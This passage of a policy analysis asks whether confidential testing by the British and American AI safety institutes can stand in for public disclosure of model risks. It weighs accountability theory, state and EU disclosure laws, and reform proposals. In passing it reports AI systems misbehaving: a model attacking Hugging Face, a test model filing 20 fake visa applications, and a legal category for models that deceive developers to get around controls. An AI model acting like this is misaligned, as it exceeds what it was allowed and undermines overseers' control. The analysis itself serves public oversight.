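| Half a published fact | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If unpublished facts are worth a quarter as much as published ones, false reassurance equal to one fact cancels the benefit of the institute's private work, and the institute again has to publish six facts. The real values are unknown and will differ between findings. But a developer can reduce the harm from false reassurance, without revealing a dangerous method, by stating the main conclusion wherever it mentions the test.

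## Can a body without statutory powers stand in for the public?

People who learn about a risk can take precautions, decide whether to accept it, hold whoever created it to account, and join others in deciding what the government should do. When a developer tells an institute instead of the public, people lose the chance to do any of this. Testing by an institute can therefore substitute for public disclosure only if the institute can do these things for the public or make them unnecessary.

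### What people do with knowledge of a risk

Some precautions are easy to hand over to an institute. If an institute persuades the developer in the hospital example to repair its safeguard, the hospital is safer even if it never hears of the flaw. But some precautions depend on the person at risk. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures on trust, observes that people who really mistrust their tap water boil it or drink something else. Similarly, the hospital might cut its patient records off from the rest of its network until the developer has fixed the model. An institute cannot do that for the hospital, and probably doesn't know which hospitals most need to do it.

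The decision to accept or refuse a risk is harder to delegate. The philosopher O'Neill values informed consent because it shows that a transaction did not rely on deception or coercion, and she thinks it requires information that people can check. A hospital that buys a model after reading that the developer tested it with a government partner has not consented to a model that complies with one in five disguised requests. People often let experts judge for them, but a patient who relies on a surgeon's explanation of an operation can question the surgeon or find another one. The hospital did not choose the institute and may not know that there is anything to ask.

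The institutes have a stronger case, however, where individual consent is impossible. As O'Neill points out, nobody can opt out of a public harm. Someone who never uses a chatbot still faces the risk that a stranger will use it to make a toxin. Governments have to manage such risks for everyone, and they can sensibly rely on specialist testers. But the people who bear the risk should still decide how much of it to accept, and they can only do that through politics.

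An institute can stand in for the public only if the public has some knowledge of its own. Sagar's (2007) *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that, at a minimum, citizens must have a right to information, whether or not they use it, if elections are to check government. Public opinion can be a check only if people can form views independently of government direction. An institute can advise a minister on policy, but it can't form opinions for the public, and it can help people decide only by giving them information.

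A stand-in is most useful for holding a company to account, as auditors and ombudsmen already do on other people's behalf. The public can also do this itself. *Accountability, Legitimacy, and the Court of Public Opinion* (2014) describes how, while governments were reluctant to curb corporate power, campaigners put pressure on companies directly and sometimes got them to change. But people can campaign against a weak safeguard only if they know it is weak.

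### Why a test is not yet an account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information.

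A voluntary test of a model meets little of this definition. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the duty on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but he also requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward instead of giving whatever account it likes. A developer that volunteers for testing can still choose which models to submit and what to say about them.

Testers also cannot learn from the model alone why the developer's managers chose its safeguards or thought the remaining risk tolerable. They can ask, but the developer can decline to answer. The British institute's director told MPs that the institute does not approve or reject models for release.

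The same definition counts against relying on publication alone. Bovens separates transparency from accountability because information can be released to the public without any particular forum scrutinizing it. No reader of a system card has a duty to examine it. An institute can be a reader with that duty, which is a good reason to have one alongside publication, but it could replace publication only if it were an adequate forum by itself.

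In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Rubenstein (2007) notes that less powerful people often cannot hold a powerful actor to account because they have no means of punishing it. A third party may be able to do so for them, which Rubenstein calls surrogate accountability. She considers it usually inferior to ordinary accountability, though it provides some of the same benefits and has a few advantages of its own.

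The case for a surrogate assumes that the people it serves are too weak to punish developers themselves. That is largely true of an individual user, who can do little to punish OpenAI or Google. It is less true of a hospital, which can cancel a contract, or a legislature, which can pass a law. These institutions mainly lack information, so a developer that withholds it creates the weakness that is supposed to justify the surrogate.

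Together, the theories suggest that a body standing in for the public needs five things, though no single theory lists them all. These are authorisation from the people it acts for, enough knowledge, independence, some power to act on what it finds, and a practice of reporting back.

### Who appoints the stand-in?

*Self-Authorized Representatives* (Montanaro, 2008) explains that democratic representation usually involves both authorisation and accountability. For example, voters elect a senator and can later vote the senator out. The paper examines the growing number of people and groups that claim to represent others without formal authorisation.

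The institutes have some claim to represent the public because elected governments set them up. But their job is to test models and inform officials, not to receive information in the public's place. A developer that treats an institute as a substitute for disclosure is in effect choosing who represents the public. Because the institutes have no statutory powers, the developer can also end that arrangement by withholding its next model.

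Appointment matters because even a sincere stand-in may want something different from the people it represents. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes that promote workers' rights in developing countries. In most of them, consumers and activists hold the managers to account on the workers' behalf. Some of the resulting policies appeared unwelcome to the people they were meant to help.

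An AI institute could make the same mistake. The American institute concentrates on threats to national security, which are not the main concern of a parent worried about how a chatbot talks to a teenager. The British institute has also studied people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so its work is somewhat closer to that parent's concerns.

Defenders of the institutes can reasonably reply that voters have authorised them through elections. Bovens describes how, in a parliamentary system, voters entrust power to representatives, who entrust most of it to ministers, who entrust some of it to civil servants, with each group answering to the one before it. The British institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, whose ministers answer to Parliament. The American institute belongs to a department whose head serves an elected President and depends on Congress for money. The public has authorised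 armies and intelligence services in much the same way, without expecting to vote on each secret they keep.

This reply shows that the institutes are legitimate public bodies, but not that they can replace disclosure, because everyone in the chain can judge only what they can see.

The British government has declined to tell Parliament which models the institute receives. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a committee chair after a newspaper had reported it. In the letter, as quoted by Kelly, he said that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners" and had long-standing arrangements to test models. A committee may find that somewhat reassuring, but cannot use it to judge whether the institute responded properly to a serious finding.

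Members of Congress can see even less of the American record. Senator Budd and Representative Khanna asked about the halt in publication but appear to have received no public answer. It isn't known whether any legislator has read the classified testing framework.

The American case also illustrates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for a decision that passes through several offices. The institute is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and officials from two White House offices reportedly helped manage it. No official has publicly taken responsibility for the instruction to stop publishing.

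Legislatures do accept ministerial secrecy on very serious matters. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) notes that the British government refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq, on the grounds that effective Cabinet government depended on confidentiality. But everyone knew about the war, so members of Parliament could question ministers about it without the minutes. If a test result is secret and nothing has gone wrong yet, members don't know there is anything to ask about. Ministers would have to answer for a disaster afterwards, but by then it would be too late for the hospital to prepare.

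A small legislative committee could review the test results in confidence, as committees in both countries do with intelligence. Its members could then hold ministers to account, but voters would still have to take the committee's word for what it had seen. Neither legislature is publicly known to have such an arrangement for its country's institute.

Even if British and American voters could hold the institutes fully to account through their governments, people in other countries could not. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability to those who delegate power from accountability to those affected by its use. Attackers can use the same models against a hospital in Brazil as against one in Ohio, but the Brazilian hospital's staff and patients elect neither government. They have not authorised either institute, and can benefit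 from the findings only if the institutes publish them, pass them to other governments or get the developer to fix the problem.

### Knowing enough

O'Neill provides the best theoretical support for disclosing to an expert body instead of the public. She doubts that ever more transparency builds trust, because people are confused by more information than they can sort, and officials who expect their words to be published may "massage the truth". She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. She wants professionals and institutions to account for themselves to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it".

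The institutes are experienced testers. The British institute has more staff, while the American one can draw on classified knowledge and often gets versions of models with reduced safeguards. Both therefore know more than almost any other outsider about what certain models can do. But they have often lacked time, as when the British institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, and they learn little from an ordinary test about a developer's internal incidents or the reasons for its decisions. They therefore know too little about a developer's conduct to speak for the public on it.

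Partial knowledge also makes false reassurance more likely. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy. If the institute in the hospital example ran out of time before it tried splitting the request into small steps, the hospital might buy the model with more confidence than if the institute had not tested it.

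### Independence from developers and from ministers

Regulators have long faced a dilemma over how close to get to the companies they deal with. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments regulate business, argue that the conditions that help a regulator and a company to cooperate also help the company to capture the regulator, meaning that the regulator starts to serve the company's interests. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that an agency was more likely to cooperate than to prosecute if:

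- it regulated few companies;
- the companies all belonged to one industry;
- the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies;
- many of its inspectors had worked in the industry.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do. In their example, taken from the political scientist John Scholz, a company can comply with a pollution rule or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or punitive. If both cooperate, the company removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million. In the short run, the company could save money by evading the rule while the regulator is flexible, and the regulator could gain by punishing a company that is doing its best. But if they expect to meet again, each can retaliate next time, so both do better by cooperating. The same repeated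 meetings give the company time to find out which officials it can win over.

The institutes fit most of this description. They deal repeatedly with a handful of companies in one industry and recruit from the same small pool of specialists. One former American director had worked at Anthropic. The repairs that developers made after the institutes' tests suggest that cooperation has worked, but the same conditions that help cooperation also make capture more likely.

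In one respect, the institutes are in a weaker position than the regulator in the game, which can retaliate with penalties. An institute's main way to punish a developer is to publish, and the developer could respond by withholding the models the institute needs for future tests. De Zoete wrote in his letter, which Mint also quotes, that the institute's "trusted relationships", presumably with developers, enabled it to test important models. To represent the public, the institute would sometimes have to put those relationships at risk.

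There is little evidence that developers have captured the British institute. It has published damaging results about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies whose cooperation it depends on. Four weeks after it published its account of Mythos 5's misconduct, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. This does not appear to have been retaliation, because no other organisation outside the United States had the model either, and ITPro reports that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

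Neither institute is independent of its government. The British institute published its directors' November warning because the Prime Minister asked it to, and another Prime Minister could ask it not to publish. In the US, a director has already been removed and the institute has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing.

To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations with the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety, their simplest example, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the inspection, receives the report, and can take the company to court if the inspector will not. Most Australian states had reformed their workplace rules along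 these lines.

The group can have interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest, for example, that car rental firms might be suitable guardians of car quality. Similarly, an association of hospitals could send a security specialist to the British institute's meetings with a developer. The specialist would learn that the model complied with one in five disguised requests, could ask why the developer thought this tolerable, and could object if the institute did not pursue the matter. The wording of the requests would not be disclosed outside the meetings.

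This would be a real improvement on telling only the institute, but it would not make secrecy safe, because developers or the government could win over the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this, with rival groups ready to accuse the first one of selling out and take its place. Rivals can only do that if they know what was agreed, so Ayres and Braithwaite want information about regulatory deals to be freely available to the members of many such groups. This safeguard works less well the more confidential the meeting is. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that they still underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups.

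Neither institute is known to have given an outside group such a role. If one did, the group would have less power than a union representative, because the agreements are voluntary and there is no statute it could ask a court to enforce.

### Acting on a finding and reporting back

Bovens does not require the forum to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and many public auditors can expose a failure and suggest a remedy, but leave parliament to press the minister. This helps the British institute's case, because it can take a finding to the Prime Minister or the National Cyber Security Centre. Its influence has helped get safeguards repaired. But no developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of one of its findings, so it is unclear how far that influence would go when a great deal of money was at stake.

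The American institute has less influence, but it belongs to a government that has acted more forcefully. In June 2026 its parent department got Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers, apparently with little regard to the institute's tests. The consequence for Anthropic was severe, but the public did not see a forum examine the evidence and explain its judgement. A government that acts like this may stop safe models as well as dangerous ones, for reasons nobody can check.

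Reporting back is necessary even if much of the detail has to remain secret. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) frames this requirement as second-order publicity, under which a government may keep something secret if citizens can openly debate its decision to do so. This suits AI testing well because a government could publish what kinds of result it withholds, who decides, and when it will review the decision, without giving attackers useful information.

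Thompson claims that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons for openness, but Mokrosinska (2018) objects in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that his arguments do not show which values these are. Her own explanation starts from people's need for information to act and choose freely. Because people disagree about how much of the government's information they need for this, she argues, a democracy has to decide by legislation what they may see, and therefore also what the government may withhold.

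Her argument justifies secrecy more firmly than Thompson's, but the institutes have a harder time relying on it. Both countries' general laws on access to government records don't specify which test results an AI institute should publish. Officials and developers have settled that in unpublished agreements, so citizens cannot debate the terms, which their representatives did not set.

A government might say that its policy would survive debate if people knew all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a test of this sort in Immanuel Kant's work. The test requires only that officials could publicly state the principle behind an action, so it leaves room for actual secrecy. But the philosopher David Luban, whom the encyclopedia quotes, suggests that officials are more likely to make policies that can withstand publicity if they face a real prospect of it.

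The British government partly meets Thompson's requirement because it admits to withholding some results and gives general reasons, but it has no public rule for deciding which results to withhold. The American government has neither confirmed nor explained the reported halt, and people can't properly debate a policy without knowing whether it exists.

| Condition | British institute | American institute |
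|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Partly met: ministers created it to inform government, not to replace disclosure | Partly met: similar, with a mission centred on industry |
| Sufficient knowledge | Partly met: strong on models it receives, weak on developers' conduct | Partly met: better access to classified expertise, but fewer staff |
| Independence | Partly met for developers; not met for ministers | Unclear for developers; not met for the White House |
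| Power to act | Partly met: influence only | Barely met: little influence on a government that has restricted models |
| Reporting back | Partly met: many results, but no public rule | Not met for American models since 2024 |

On this record, neither institute can fully stand in for the public on any finding. The UK institute comes closest with its hacking tests, but largely because it publishes the results, which is a form of public disclosure, not a substitute for it.

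Either institute could, however, hold the details of a dangerous method on the public's behalf, provided the rest of the finding is public. A hospital protecting itself or a voter forming an opinion needs to know only that the weakness exists and that someone competent has the details, not the exact requests that got past a safeguard.

No public body would do well on this list. Parliamentary committees lack expertise, auditors lack power, and courts see only the cases that reach them. That is a good reason to value an institute that meets several conditions in part. But a developer that relies on the substitution claim asks people to give up their own knowledge in return for this oversight, which committees, auditors and courts do not usually do.

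### Whether legal power is necessary or sufficient

The institutes' lack of legal power is not their only problem. American bank supervisors have extensive legal powers and knowledge, yet their confidential examinations did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Because the supervisors did not report their findings to the public, depositors could not tell whether they were using their powers well.

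Legal power can also fail when the other side refuses to obey. Mokrosinska describes how Serbia's information commissioner ordered the country's intelligence agency to give classified information to a campaign group in Belgrade. The order was valid, but the agency refused, and the group had to go to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in its favour in 2013.

Ayres and Braithwaite give a contrary example. In the early years of the Reagan administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency had the legal power to punish polluters but was using it much less. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, could not make the agency prosecute anyone, but it could count enforcement actions. In 1982 it found that those under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak. A political backlash followed, and by 1984 enforcement was 30% above the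 1977 level.

The case shows that a regulator with legal power can neglect the public's interest, and that an investigator without power over the regulator can expose the neglect. It does not test openness against secrecy, because the environmental agency was not especially secretive. The auditor's report was also probably not the only cause of the recovery, which Ayres and Braithwaite attribute to the backlash in general.

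A body therefore does not strictly need the power to give orders to stand in for the public, and that power alone is not enough. But the General Accounting Office had advantages that the AI institutes lack. The law entitled it to see federal agencies' records, it reported to a legislature that could act on its findings, and it did not need an agency's goodwill to do the next audit. The British institute can examine an unreleased model only while the developer allows it, and can publish the results only while ministers allow it. The American institute also needs permission from the developer and the government, and it appears to have lost the government's permission to publish results on American models.

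## What would legal duties add to voluntary testing?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose risks. Unlike access agreements with the institutes, which developers can decline, these laws are binding, and parts of them require publication. Developers must also give some of the most sensitive information to officials in confidence, but none of the laws names either institute as the recipient.

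### What the state laws make public

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Most of Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies from 2028. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, most of the Illinois duties overlap with those in the other two states.

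All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, sets out what these large developers must publish. They must post a framework on their website explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of such risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can go in the system card.

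A company may redact information to the extent needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds resemble those in the Seoul clause, but the company must now describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers can at least see that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

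In the toxin example, the developer would probably have to publish a summary of its finding that the model helped novices. The laws do not define how detailed the summary must be, so one sentence might be enough. But a developer that mentioned the government test and hid the bad result would take a legal risk, because all three states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

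The hospital example probably falls outside these laws. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A criminal who directs a model to write break-in software is arguably overseeing it, so even a very destructive attack on hospitals might not count, and the developer could lawfully withhold the one-in-five figure.

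### What only officials receive

Large developers also send state offices a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to these offices, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

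All three laws exempt both kinds of report from public-records requests. Each state's legislators and governor will get an annual report that pools and anonymises incident information. California's reports start in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few large developers, these reports may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

For dangers from a developer's internal use of its models, the states have in effect written into law the claim that reporting to government can substitute for public disclosure. The developer's public framework has to explain how it manages such dangers in general, but the developer can report a particular danger to the state office alone.

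This is still better than a private agreement to keep a finding secret, because the company cannot refuse to report and legislators approved the secrecy openly. California's legislators explained in the law that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That comes much closer to Thompson's second-order publicity than the institutes' unpublished agreements do. However, the exemption covers the whole of each report, including facts that would rarely help an attacker, such as the date of an incident.

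The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some categories in this way late in the bill's passage. The main exception to the injury requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack unless this exception applied.

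California's whistleblower protection also distinguishes between officials and the public. The act protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper.

### Who can demand more, and what follows a breach

None of the three states gives officials an express right to demand a model or order a test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the most adaptable of the three laws. It lets the responsible office make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so the office might make more information public without new legislation.

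Illinois relies on auditors instead, and is the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

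Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy and can request access only to a redacted version, so the auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, can know more than the officials who enforce the law.

The audit covers the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety rules, which model tests cannot show. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's transparency rules, not whether a particular model is safe, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

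The law forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, so firms that want to be hired again have a reason not to be too harsh. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have both AI safety expertise and formal audit experience. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that the new industry could grow, but the final law does not require them.

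The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a hospital could not. A public lawsuit might harm a company more through lost reputation than through the fine, but the attorney general first has to find out about the breach.

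The European Commission can compel providers of general-purpose models in ways that neither institute can. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information from them, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also provides for fines.

Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". These providers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, according to Baker Botts' *EU Releases General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and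 model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Unlike the state laws, AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also covers information for "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. For example, a firm that sells software to hospitals could receive documentation that the hospitals never see.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
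|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | AI Office; also national authorities for serious incidents |
| What must be published | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted report | Summaries, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
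| Who can demand more | No express power to demand a model | Office can make further rules | Auditor sees unredacted material; officials do not | Commission can demand information and model access |
| What follows a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines or a recall |

### Bills that would change the institutes

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a US House committee approved in June 2026, would write the US institute's role into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Transformer reports that some legislators wanted more, but a procedural rule capped the amount. The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and gain further powers.

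A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish or sideline the institute. But according to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the institute continue its present work with more stability. Developers could presumably still refuse access, and officials could still order the institute to stop publishing unless the law protected publication.

The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the US institute and move it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The institute would license and oversee the organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations, so the institute would have only indirect power over developers.

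That draft also contained a clause overriding state AI laws, which was too broad for most Democrats and badly damaged the draft's chances of passing. Depending on its wording, a federal law of this kind could strengthen the institute but remove the publication duties in state laws, so the public might learn less even though officials knew more.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. As of July, the draft act had not been introduced, although its sponsors had tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

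In Britain, MPs and companies have called for legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic asked Parliament in October to regulate them, according to Infobae, but no government bill on frontier AI appears to have followed by early December. A useful bill would have to give the institute powers as well as statutory status. It could let the institute demand access to any frontier model sold in Britain, publish summaries without a minister's permission, and report to a parliamentary committee.

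Such a law might lead some companies to launch later in Britain, or not at all. A duty tied to British sales would also not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the White House again asked companies to hold models back, they could obey both governments by keeping those models off the British market.

### The voluntary promises of autumn 2026

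While these bills were pending, the Trump administration obtained new promises from companies. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the September 2026 White House accord as a set of voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight. President Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

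Auditors could learn about a developer's conduct as well as its models, as in Illinois. But neither article mentions a promise to publish what the auditors find, and a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

The same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company could see how staff use an unreleased model and hear about an incident soon after it happens, which would address the largest gap in the institutes' knowledge. But evaluators who depend on the company for daily access may find it harder to criticise the company, so it matters whether they can publish their conclusions and whether the company can remove them.

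In October the administration used stronger language. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said companies had a duty to report security incidents and repair the harm. It said this after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

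Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency towards those affected and the public, according to the Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from RMF24. This is a better standard than telling only officials. Anthropic partly met it by publishing a report on several incidents, but did not name the systems involved.

But the announcement included no penalties or means of checking compliance. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. Until a law backs the duty, a company that conceals an incident risks angering the administration but has not necessarily broken any federal reporting rule.

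A federal scheme could also affect the state laws. California may let developers follow a comparable federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own rules, even if that standard does not require them to report to California. New York would still receive copies of the reports. If the federal scheme were confidential and had no annual summary, California's legislators could learn less than they do under current law.

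### Reforms that need no statute

Governments could fix several failures in voluntary testing by changing their own practices. These reforms would work best in Britain, where the institute already publishes results about named models. In the United States, they would depend on the same White House that reportedly stopped publication, so the case for legislation is stronger there.

The easiest reform is to publish the access agreements. Outsiders could then see whether a developer can veto publication, how early it has to provide a model and whether it must supply a version without safeguards. Britain has already published its general memoranda with three developers, and it could do the same for the testing agreements, removing only the details of security arrangements. Some developers might resist granting generous access if competitors could read the terms and ask for less demanding ones,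 but the public has little reason for confidence in agreements that no outsider can read.

The institutes could also keep a public register of tests, so that outsiders would know whether a model without published results had been tested. An entry could give the model's name, the dates of access, the subjects tested and whether the safeguards were on. Ministers object to giving a running commentary, but an entry that appears only after release would reveal little about a company's launch plans. The main danger is that customers would assume a tested model is safe. Each entry should therefore include the institute's main conclusion or state that it has not published one.

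A fixed deadline for a public summary would deal with results that remain unpublished indefinitely. Thirty days after release is realistic, because both 2024 reports and the British institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra came out within that time. If a serious flaw had not been fixed, the institute could extend the deadline, provided it published a reason and a new date.

The summary could leave out methods and, where necessary, scores. But writing it would take staff away from testing, and some developers might share less confidential information with the institute. These effects are hard to estimate. A deadline for publishing the summary would be worthwhile if developers still shared enough for the institute to find flaws and the public reliably learned the main conclusions.

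If a company refuses access to a model, the institute could publish a notice on the day the company first gives that model to outside customers. Such a notice would have revealed at once that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Using that date would also prevent arguments about whether a trial version counts as a release. The institute need not accuse the company of anything, because the company might have obeyed a request from Washington. The notice should also state how long any access lasted, or a developer could avoid embarrassment by handing over the model the night before release. These notices would strain relations with companies and the American government, on whose goodwill access depends.

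Some findings would remain too dangerous to publish. A small committee of legislators from outside the executive could receive confidential briefings on them, and could ask why a developer released a model despite a warning or why ministers were withholding a result. Members would need security clearance and technical advisers, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak. The committee could publish how many findings it had reviewed and whether it agreed that they should stay secret, so that voters would know findings were being withheld and could question the decision.
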